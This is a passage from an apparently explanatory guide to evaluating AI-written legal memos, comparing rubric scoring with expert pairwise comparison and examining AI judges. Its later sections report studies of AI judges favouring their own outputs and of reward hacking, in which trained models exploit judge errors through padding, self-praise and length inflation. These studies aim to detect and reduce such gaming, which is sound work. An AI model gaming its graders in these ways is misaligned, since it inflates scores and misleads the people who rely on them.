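It is easier to work with the memo's strength, *s* = *e*^*θ*. A memo with twice the strength of another should win two out of three comparisons between them. Software can find the strengths by starting with equal values and repeatedly recalculating each one as

$$s_i = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} \dfrac{n_{ij}}{s_i + s_j}},$$

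where *W* is the memo's total number of wins and *n* is the number of times two memos met. Here the strengths settle at a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1. For memo A, for example, the formula gives 22 / (15/6 + 15/5) = 4, so another round changes nothing. The strengths also match the table, since A should beat B in 4/(4 + 2) of their comparisons, or 10 out of 15.

A count of wins gives the same order in this example because the partners compared each pair equally often. Suppose they add memo D, which they compare only with A, and memo E, which they compare only with C, and each wins 5 of its 15 comparisons. A win count would rank D and E equal. The model gives D a strength of 2, level with B, and E a strength of 0.5, because D's wins came against a much better memo. The partners therefore don't have to compare every pair.

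The model assumes that one scale of quality explains all the choices. If partners preferred A to B for its advice, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, no set of strengths could reproduce all three results. The strengths are also relative, so multiplying them all by ten would predict the same choices. A memo could still rank first even if all three gave the client wrong advice.

### Lawyers use both methods in JudgmentBench

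Yang and colleagues tested side-by-side comparison against rubric scoring on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to prepare questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

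Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs at three levels of quality for every task. Each prompt listed six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The researchers set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" and changed nothing else in the prompt. They generated 50 versions at each level so that the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad output.

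A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers. GPT-5.4 also compared pairs of outputs, preferring the excellent output to the good one 69 times out of 100 and the good output to the intermediate one 67 times. Other ways of creating the levels produced agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers avoided them because they might have made comparison too easy.

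The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three on the rubric or chose the better output in each of the three possible pairs. The methods alternated from task to task, and comparisons did not allow ties. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
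| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rank correlation, the researchers combined all the judgements on a task into one ranking of the three levels. A ranking scores 1 if it is in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if it is reversed. For single judgements, they counted the output with the higher rubric score as the lawyer's choice and gave half credit for equal scores. The difference in single judgements was 12.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 18.6.

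Comparison does not always save time, because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Twenty memos form 190 pairs, which would take about six hours to compare at the median speed, whereas scoring the memos on a rubric would take just over an hour and a half. The two methods would take the same time if the firm made 49 comparisons, with each memo appearing in about five. But these times don't include writing the rubrics, which comparison doesn't require.

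### How pooling magnifies a small edge

A lawyer's single comparison matched the intended order only 12.7 percentage points more often than a pair of rubric scores did. The two methods' combined rankings still differed greatly, because combining many judgements cancels much of their random error.

The 30 tasks each had three pairs of levels, so the 1,530 comparisons amount to an average of 17 per pair. If 17 people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the probability that the majority is right is

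$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k} p^k (1-p)^{17-k}.$$

At 67% accuracy, the majority is right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, it is right only about 64% of the time.

This is an illustration, since Yang and colleagues averaged rubric scores rather than taking a majority vote. In their actual results, comparison put the higher level first in 91% of the 90 pairs of levels, which is similar to the illustration. Average rubric scores did so in 57%, somewhat less than in the illustration.

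The assumption of independence also looks reasonable. When two lawyers compared the same levels on the same task, usually reading different versions, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. Independent lawyers with 66.9% accuracy would agree about 56% of the time (0.669² + 0.331² ≈ 0.557).

The more relevant row of the table depends on how the firm will use the judgements. If it is ranking AI systems, it can combine hundreds of choices, which makes even a small edge useful. If one partner is choosing between two drafts, the 66.9% figure is the better guide, and she will often prefer the output from the lower level.

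Pooling also magnifies shared mistakes. If two thirds of lawyers prefer whichever memo is longer, a panel of 17 will nearly always put the longer memo first, whether or not it is better. Collecting more rubric scores doesn't help either if the rubric gives a worse output a slightly higher average, because more scores make the averages more precise without correcting the order.

### How much of the preference was length

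The excellent outputs were longer on average than the others on all 30 tasks, and typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. The higher-quality output was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so someone choosing by length alone would have been much more accurate than the lawyers.

To separate length from the other differences, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons with the same excellent outputs but new versions of the weaker ones. The model made each new version longer than the excellent output by about as much as the original had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the new version had about 1,400. The lawyers chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original comparisons.

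The researchers interpret this drop with a simple model. It splits the preference for excellent outputs into a part due to length, *L*, and a part due to everything else, *Q*. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of *L*:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

The solution is *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, with a wide 95% interval from roughly 44% to 94%. If both outputs were the same length, lawyers would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time, and a majority of 17 lawyers would be right about 72% of the time instead of 93%.

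These figures don't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, so the longer version of a weak output may have been better than the original. The model also assumes that being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

On the other hand, lawyers chose the excellent output in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest differences in length and only slightly more often, 65.7%, in those with the largest. They may have been influenced by which output was longer, regardless of how much longer it was. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it isn't known how much of comparison's advantage over rubrics would remain.

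A firm that compares memos should record their lengths and report how often the longer one wins. It can also ask every system for the same number of words, or pair memos of similar length. If one system still tends to write more, the firm could run a small reversal experiment like this one to measure how much the extra length affects that system's ranking.

### Artificial quality and imperfect rubrics

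In the main study, all six qualities rose and fell together, which is the weakness Nagl pointed out. To see whether this mattered, the researchers generated outputs with mixed levels of these qualities and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs with both methods. Its side-by-side comparisons favoured the intended winner 58% of the time, and its rubric scores did so 45% of the time. Side-by-side comparison had a similar advantage when GPT-5.4 judged the original outputs, but no lawyers judged the mixed ones.

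It is also uncertain whether the best lawyers would choose the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience favoured the higher level in 74.3% of their comparisons, while those with at least 20 years did so in only 55.7%. The senior group had just seven members, so the difference may be due to chance. But they may also have been less impressed by extra length, or valued things that were not in the prompt. In that case, a method that departs from the intended order could sometimes be right.

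The rubrics might have done better with different criteria. When the researchers compared outputs from different quality levels on one criterion at a time, the two received the same points in about three quarters of cases. The higher-quality output scored better in about 14% and worse in about 11%. A tie can be correct, since two memos that both state the notice period deserve the same point for it, but with so many ties, a few marks decided which output ranked higher.

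Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics. Most concerned one of the six qualities the researchers had varied, but that quality was usually completeness. Criteria for depth or handling of ambiguity might have separated the levels better. The excellent level outscored the intermediate one on 57% of tasks, and removing the penalties raised that only to 63%, so the penalties weren't the main problem.

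JudgmentBench is good evidence that side-by-side comparison ranked its outputs better than its rubrics did, but much weaker evidence that comparison measures the quality of legal work better than any rubric could.

### The case for rubrics

Suppose partners prefer the firm's new AI system to the old one in 60% of comparisons. The developer learns that the new system is better on average, but not what to improve. A rubric could show that 30% of the new system's memos don't tell the client to send the notice by post, and the developer could work on that.

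People can also check that 30% against the memos, but they have no equivalent way to check a ranking that combines hundreds of preferences. Yang and colleagues see this as a reason to keep rubrics wherever people need to know what an evaluation measures, even though the rubrics in their study ranked outputs poorly.

A rubric can also score a new memo by itself, while a comparison needs another memo for the same request. A rubric can remind an expert to check something easy to overlook, such as the live formulas that the investment bankers forgot.

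The two methods can work together. Yang and colleagues suggest giving experts the rubric as guidance while they compare outputs, without asking them to score anything. Researchers have also begun to derive rubrics from comparisons, much as an evaluator can find new criteria by asking a partner why one memo is better than another.

### Comparing AI outputs with professionals' work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used expert comparison on a much larger scale. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

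Experts in each occupation were given the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled outputs for each task in a public set of 220, and they ranked the outputs. The human baseline was the professional's own work. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

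A side-by-side comparison took over an hour on average in GDPval, but less than two minutes in JudgmentBench. GDPval's outputs included spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering drawings, and its experts wrote detailed justifications. JudgmentBench made comments optional and asked lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on a judgement. Comparison is fast only if a quick reading is enough to find the important differences.

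The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one declared a tie and the other chose a winner. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and random choices would agree 50% of the time if nobody declared a tie. A single expert's choice is therefore modest evidence even after an hour's work, and the benchmark's results depend on combining many experts' choices.

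### Why the models lost

The written justifications supply some of the detail that a preference alone leaves out. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted them by the main reason for each loss. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they did not follow instructions. Gemini and Grok, for example, often failed to provide a promised file or to use the reference data. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

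An output that doesn't follow instructions doesn't meet the specification, and a good checklist would have caught many of these failures. A GDPval loss is therefore different from a maintainer's rejection of code that passed its tests. The benchmark measures how AI work compares with professional work overall, not how often experts reject outputs that satisfy a rubric.

An output can also lose a comparison and still be useful. Other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost and most often called its output "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they preferred the model's output, contrary to the original verdict. GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons. Even if it lost all the others, only about 18% of its outputs (0.61 × 0.29) were both worse than the professional's and unfit for use.

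Presentation evidently influenced some choices. Prompting GPT-5 to check its layout and calculations and to avoid unnecessary words eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and raised its win rate by five percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. However, different kinds of work use different formats, so the better-looking files may not explain the whole difference.

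A slide deck can fall short of professional standards because it is ugly, and a memo can be more useful because it is longer. To measure how much appearance matters, an evaluator can lay out the same content in two ways and have different experts compare each version with the same competing output.

### GDPval results in 2026

The share of wins or ties has since risen sharply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, gives these figures:

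| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI built the benchmark and used it to evaluate its own models and its competitors', so independent replication would be valuable. The figures also combine wins with ties. Most importantly, they don't show that 84.9% of GPT-5.5's outputs were ready to use. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their estimates of time savings didn't account for the possibility that the professional's output was also undesirable.

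A newer way to use the same tasks is to compare models with each other. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported ratings of this kind, 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,759.6 for Claude Fable 5, and no win rate against professionals. They come from an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which turns blind pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings. Elo, best known from chess, has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. By convention,

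$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}},$$

where *R* is a rating. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 2.1 with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and each rating has a margin of at least 25 points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

Artificial Analysis anchors the scale by fixing another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 would be expected to beat it about 82% of the time. A professional's work would be a more informative anchor, because ratings based only on comparisons between models can't show how close any model comes to professional quality.

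### A guide to choosing

The choice depends on what the firm wants to find out.

| Question | Method | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two systems writes better memos overall? | Comparison, with many pairs and several partners | Report how often the longer memo wins |
| What should the developer improve? | Rubric | Look at individual criteria as well as the total |
| Does a memo contain the required facts? | Rubric | Give the judge the correct facts |
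| Which draft shows better judgement or style? | Comparison, with a written reason | Check whether partners with other backgrounds agree |
| Has the system improved since last year? | Comparison with saved memos, or the same rubric | Have the same people judge old and new memos together |
| Can this memo go to the client? | A partner's decision to accept or refuse it | Don't infer acceptance from a win or a high score |

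If the firm can afford both methods, it can use comparisons to rank its systems and a rubric to find out why one of them loses. If partners keep preferring memos that score lower on the rubric, the rubric may lack a criterion, or the partners may be favoring longer memos.

The better of two memos may still be unusable. Suppose partners prefer memo A to memo B in 12 of 15 comparisons because it opens with a clear recommendation. If both memos tell the client to give notice by email when the contract requires post, the firm can't send either one. More comparisons would make it more certain that partners prefer A, but they wouldn't reveal the error.

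The firm can find such cases by asking the partner after each comparison whether she would send either memo as it stands. She has already read both, so answering takes little extra time, although she should check the decisive clauses before she says yes. If she prefers A but would send neither, the firm records a win for A and two refusals.

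## Using an AI judge, and training a model on its scores

A partner needs several minutes to mark one memo, so a firm that produces hundreds of memos will want an AI judge to do most of the marking. The firm then has to find out how often the judge is right. This matters even more if the firm trains its AI system on the judge's scores, because training rewards whatever the judge scores highly, including memos it overrates.

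### How an AI judge applies a rubric

Typically, the judge receives the request, the output and the criteria in one prompt. It returns a short explanation and a yes or no for each criterion, and ordinary software then calculates the weighted score. Mahmoud and colleagues give their judges two instructions that address common mistakes. If a criterion has several parts, the judge should mark it as met only if the output meets all of them, although the output need not include every example listed after "such as". If a criterion penalizes a fault, the judge should report whether the output has that fault, not whether the output is good.

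A judge can mark a memo by reading it, but other work needs more investigation. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software tasks written by staff-level engineers, senior staff who are expected to notice problems that nobody mentioned. In one task, a user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and its 267 tests passed, but the app already had this feature. A judge that looked only at test results would have approved the work.

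The benchmark's judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, reads the record of the agent's work and can run the code. It also receives notes from the task's author on what to look for. It marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail and cites its evidence, but it isn't shown the criterion's severity. Software applies the severities afterwards, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the top two of four severity levels. More than half of these decisive criteria test something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent truthfully reported what it had checked. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts.

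### Two tests of a judge

An AI judge may be good at deciding whether an output meets a criterion but poor at deciding which of two outputs is better, so an evaluator should check each ability separately. Heiner and colleagues compared three AI models with software engineers on both tasks. One engineer's answers served as the reference, and a second engineer labelled the same work without seeing the first engineer's answers.

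| Agreement with the first engineer | Second engineer | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was this criterion met? (293 verdicts) | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Which attempt is better? (15 pairs) | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

On single criteria, the models agreed with the first engineer about as often as the second engineer did. GPT-6 Astra did no worse than the other models on single criteria, but it agreed with the first engineer much less often about which of two attempts was better. One possible reason is that more of its wrong marks fell on the criteria that decided between the two attempts.

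Fifteen pairs are too few to establish such a difference. One pair changes the rate by almost seven percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 15 is 32% to 84%. Gemini 4 Argon matched the engineer on five more pairs than GPT-6 Astra did. Even if those were the only pairs on which the two models differed, all five would favor the same model about 6% of the time if the models were equally good judges (2 × 0.5⁵).

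The criterion figures also have weaknesses. They come from only five tasks. When the three models were unanimous, both engineers saw the verdict before confirming or overturning it, which may have raised their agreement with the models and with each other. The comparison also omits GPT-6 Sol, which grades the public leaderboard. Heiner and colleagues chose it after an internal test that included these labels, but they don't publish the test's results.

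Agreement of 86% per criterion also leaves a lot of doubt about the verdict on a whole attempt. The benchmark has about six decisive criteria per task. If a judge and an engineer had a 14% chance of disagreeing on each one, independently of the others, they would agree on all six only about 40% of the time (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40). They could still both fail the attempt for different reasons. Two engineers would have the same difficulty. The law firm should therefore measure agreement on the decision it will use, such as whether a memo can go out, as well as on individual criteria.

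Agreement among AI judges is a poor substitute for this check. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each of three leading models with the other two and found that they agreed on 95% to 97% of criteria. The same models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 when compared with medical and science experts on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and 79 to 81 is within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. Still, the models shared some judgements that the experts did not.

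### What the official answer contributes

An AI judge needs something to grade against, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* tested which part of a rubric matters most. Six configurations of two inexpensive models graded answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The reliability of a single grading (ICC) was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer but no criteria. Without either one, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by about 7% of full marks.

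Removing the guidance hurt the judges' scoring less when they could work out the answer themselves. Without any guidance, they still separated good from bad answers to a mathematics question, but on questions they could check only against the official answer, the differences between scores shrank by about two thirds.

With the full rubric, paying for a stronger judge did not help. The two cheapest judges had a reliability of 0.913 as a pair, compared with 0.813 for the two most expensive. For the client memo, this suggests that the firm should pay for the partner's correct account of the two court decisions before it pays for a better model.

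No human marker took part, so these figures measure consistency rather than accuracy. The judges gave every blank answer sheet zero and the official answers 99% of full marks on average, which shows only that they recognise the extremes. The rubric made no difference on essays, which are closer to a client memo. The scores for the six writers' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks, however much guidance the judges had.

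### Judges that favour their own outputs

Companies often use a model to judge outputs that the same model, or a close relative, has written. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how much this distorts the marks. They looked at criteria that an output fails and counted how often the judge marks them as met anyway:

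$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A judge that passes 12% of its own failed outputs and 8% of other models' failed outputs has a ratio of 1.5, where 1 means no favouritism.

Twelve models wrote outputs and judged them. On programming problems, where automated tests established the right answer, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly.

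The figure of 20 sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 marked 97% of the programming criteria correctly and so seldom passed other models' failures, and dividing by a very small number gives a large ratio. GPT-5's own mistakes may also be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs into four groups by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the groups, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the ratio. For GPT-oss-120B, though, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group.

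On HealthBench, where no program can supply the right answer, the researchers compared each judge with a majority vote of five models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small model Gemma 3 4B by almost 11, differences that can change a ranking. Favouritism was stronger on penalties than on positive criteria, and it was also stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals.

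A majority vote of five models reduced self-preference on the simple instructions but did not eliminate it. Self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared outputs side by side than when they marked them against criteria, perhaps because a judge can identify its own output more easily next to another model's. The advantages that comparison had for lawyers in JudgmentBench may therefore not carry over to an AI judge comparing its own memos with another model's.

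*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* reports no self-preference, but it tested judges from only two model families, so it is weak evidence that the bias is absent elsewhere. The official answers may have limited favouritism, but the bias appeared with the programming tests, which were just as objective. The firm can avoid the problem by choosing a judge from a developer whose systems it isn't comparing. In the staff-engineer benchmark, GPT-6 Sol grades two other OpenAI models. Both rank below three Claude models, so favouritism did not decide first place, but it could have raised the OpenAI models' scores.

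### Training on a judge's mistakes

If padding earns a point by mistake, a model trained on the judge's scores, as in the ProRubric study, will learn to pad. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it should measure does not.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced reward hacking by adding a known bias to a judge. For example, an answer earned a bonus if it praised itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, after 68 to 478 training steps. One model trained on health questions with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

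To study faults that real judges have without anyone planting them, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. They trained on each set once with a weaker judge and once with a stronger one, keeping the other settings the same across all four runs. The rubrics came from an automatically generated collection, so the cautions about model-written rubrics apply.

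A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the reference marks. It had no influence on the training. Before the runs began, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority on 1,000 questions per field:

| Training judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
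| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The last two columns give the share of all criteria that the judge credited but the panel rejected. A model can exploit these errors because they give it points for bad answers. When the judge wrongly rejects a criterion, a good answer loses points, but a bad answer isn't rewarded.

### The exploitation rate

A rising score during training mixes real improvement with undeserved points. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues tested each model on 300 new questions every 25 training steps and looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met now but not at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that every panel member rejects:

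$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If five criteria of equal weight change from not met to met, and all three panel members reject the same two, the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%.

Under the weaker judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Model size made little difference. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions trained on the medical questions with the weaker judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

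Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes these figures conservative. But the rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, even if the number of undeserved points stays the same, so the rate is best read together with an outside score.

On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weaker judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 31.9 and finished at 31.6. Training with the weaker judge still improved the model overall, but the last 250 steps, more than half of the training, lowered its score. This decline was not visible in the weaker judge's own scores, which kept rising almost to the end.

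### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the wrongly credited criteria from all four runs into three kinds. The examples in this table apply them to the client memo.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The memo states the notice period but recommends nothing, and gets credit for "states the notice period and recommends a next step" |
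| Treating an unstated point as stated | 34.6% | The memo describes the penalty clause, and gets credit for "advises the company to keep ordering" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The memo discusses termination, and gets credit for "says that the company can end the contract with 90 days' notice" |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both. The prompt had told both judges to reject partly met criteria, so instructions alone don't prevent the first kind of mistake, and compound criteria still need to be split.

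AI models both identified and sorted the mistakes, so the shares are approximate. Some mistakes of the second kind may be defensible, since a lawyer might accept a conclusion that is obvious from the memo's text but never stated.

### Better judging with an incomplete rubric

To separate bad judging from an incomplete rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the question's rubric and once without it.

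With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Since the same models judged both times, weak judges are an unlikely explanation for the reversal. When they judged without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
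| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims, mainly because they had more claims overall. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would have prevented it.

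Both sets of evaluators were AI models. Those without a rubric received a prompt that listed the qualities in the table, with instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment compares detailed criteria for each question with a general standard that puts accuracy above coverage. Most doctors would probably share that standard, but no doctor compared the answers.

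The conflict was milder on HealthBench's questions and physician-written rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoiding unwanted content. The overall rating there fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar effect. Adding one criterion about answering the question appropriately recovered part of the quality its model had lost.

Using a stronger judge still made the drop in quality smaller. By GPT-5.4's ratings, training with the weaker judge lowered overall quality in medicine by 2.26 points, while training with the stronger judge lowered it by 0.95. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31.

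### Hiding some criteria during training

If a model exploits a fixed list of criteria, another remedy is to keep changing the list. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hide a new random part of each rubric at every training step. (JudgmentBench is by a different team.) The judge marks every criterion, but the software ignores the marks for the hidden ones. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair. A needless heading that earns a point for "well organised" now earns it only when that criterion is kept, whereas a good answer does well under almost any selection.

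The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on new questions with new criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also marked these answers. The table gives Claude's scores out of 100 for the largest model (8 billion parameters). The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
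|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with none hidden. Stopping training at the peak, near step 200, would have helped far more than continuing with hidden criteria.

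The medical gains are uncertain. The largest was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose late average was 26.2 with half of the criteria hidden and 23.2 with none hidden. But a second run with half hidden averaged 23.1, no better than with none hidden. The science gains of 2.1 to 7.0 points appeared at all three model sizes and are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

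Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers. In medicine, the model averaged 27.0 late in training with this method, compared with 28.2 when the rubric was left unchanged. Hiding 60% of the criteria also did slightly worse than hiding none. Neither result is firm, because identical runs can differ so much.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same layout and the software independently hides each one in half of the steps, at least one still counts in 75% of steps. Block Dropout hides them together, which reduces this to 50%. Its late averages were higher than ordinary dropout's in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gap comes from a comparison with the weaker second run of ordinary dropout, and the first run would have beaten Block Dropout.

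Hiding criteria also can't make a judge reward a quality that nobody listed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used rubrics to score the answers, so the study shows that dropout reduced exploitation of a weak judge, but not that readers would have preferred the resulting answers.

### Knowing when to stop

Since scores often peak and then fall, an evaluator can limit the damage by stopping early. Having a panel of expensive models mark every version is costly, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers would be if the same model could not see the rubric:

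$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \big[\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

Both probabilities are averages per token (a word or part of a word), which keeps long answers from dominating. The result is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to follow the rubric without being prompted to.

Under the weaker judge, the signal peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In medicine, across three model sizes, stopping at this peak gave a model that scored at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the best version, as rated by the panel. Stopping at the training judge's highest score gave a model 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. Using the signal to decide when to stop is therefore a modest improvement that takes little extra effort.

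The signal can't detect an incomplete rubric, however, because it measures how well the model has learned that same rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the signal kept improving until the end, even though evaluators without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

### Keep one evaluation out of training

The firm should keep an evaluation that its system was never trained to do well on, and have experts check it. New questions alone are not enough. In the medical *Rubric Dropout* run without hidden criteria, the score GPT-4o-mini gave on new questions kept rising, to 72 out of 100, while the score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave fell. A second judge exposes such errors, but it will miss the same omissions if it uses the same rubric.

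Suppose the firm sets aside 100 client requests before training. At regular intervals during training, a judge from another developer scores the model's memos for 40 of them, using criteria that the partners wrote separately. If the second judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, the firm stops and returns to an earlier version. A second judge that is merely too strict can't cause this divergence, but one that dislikes long memos could, since memos may grow longer during training. The firm therefore also needs people to read the memos.

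After training, partners receive old and new memos for the other 60 requests, without seeing the rubric or knowing which system wrote each memo. They choose the better memo in each pair and decide whether they would send either one. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Yang, Guo and colleagues had experts judge their trained models' answers this way, so it is unknown how much experts would agree with the AI judges.

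The partners should also recheck the training judge by marking a sample of criteria on the new memos. Its accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards, because training favours the kinds of answer it gets wrong. By step 600 of the medical run without hidden criteria, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the criteria and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 48.7%.

The two sets of requests need to stay separate. If the firm chooses the best of 20 versions by their scores on the 40 requests, the winner's score will be somewhat too high, as probably happened with the bankers' 0.8 threshold. The partners' 60 requests don't have this problem as long as nobody uses them to choose a version. If the firm adjusts the system after seeing the partners' verdicts, it needs new requests for the next test.
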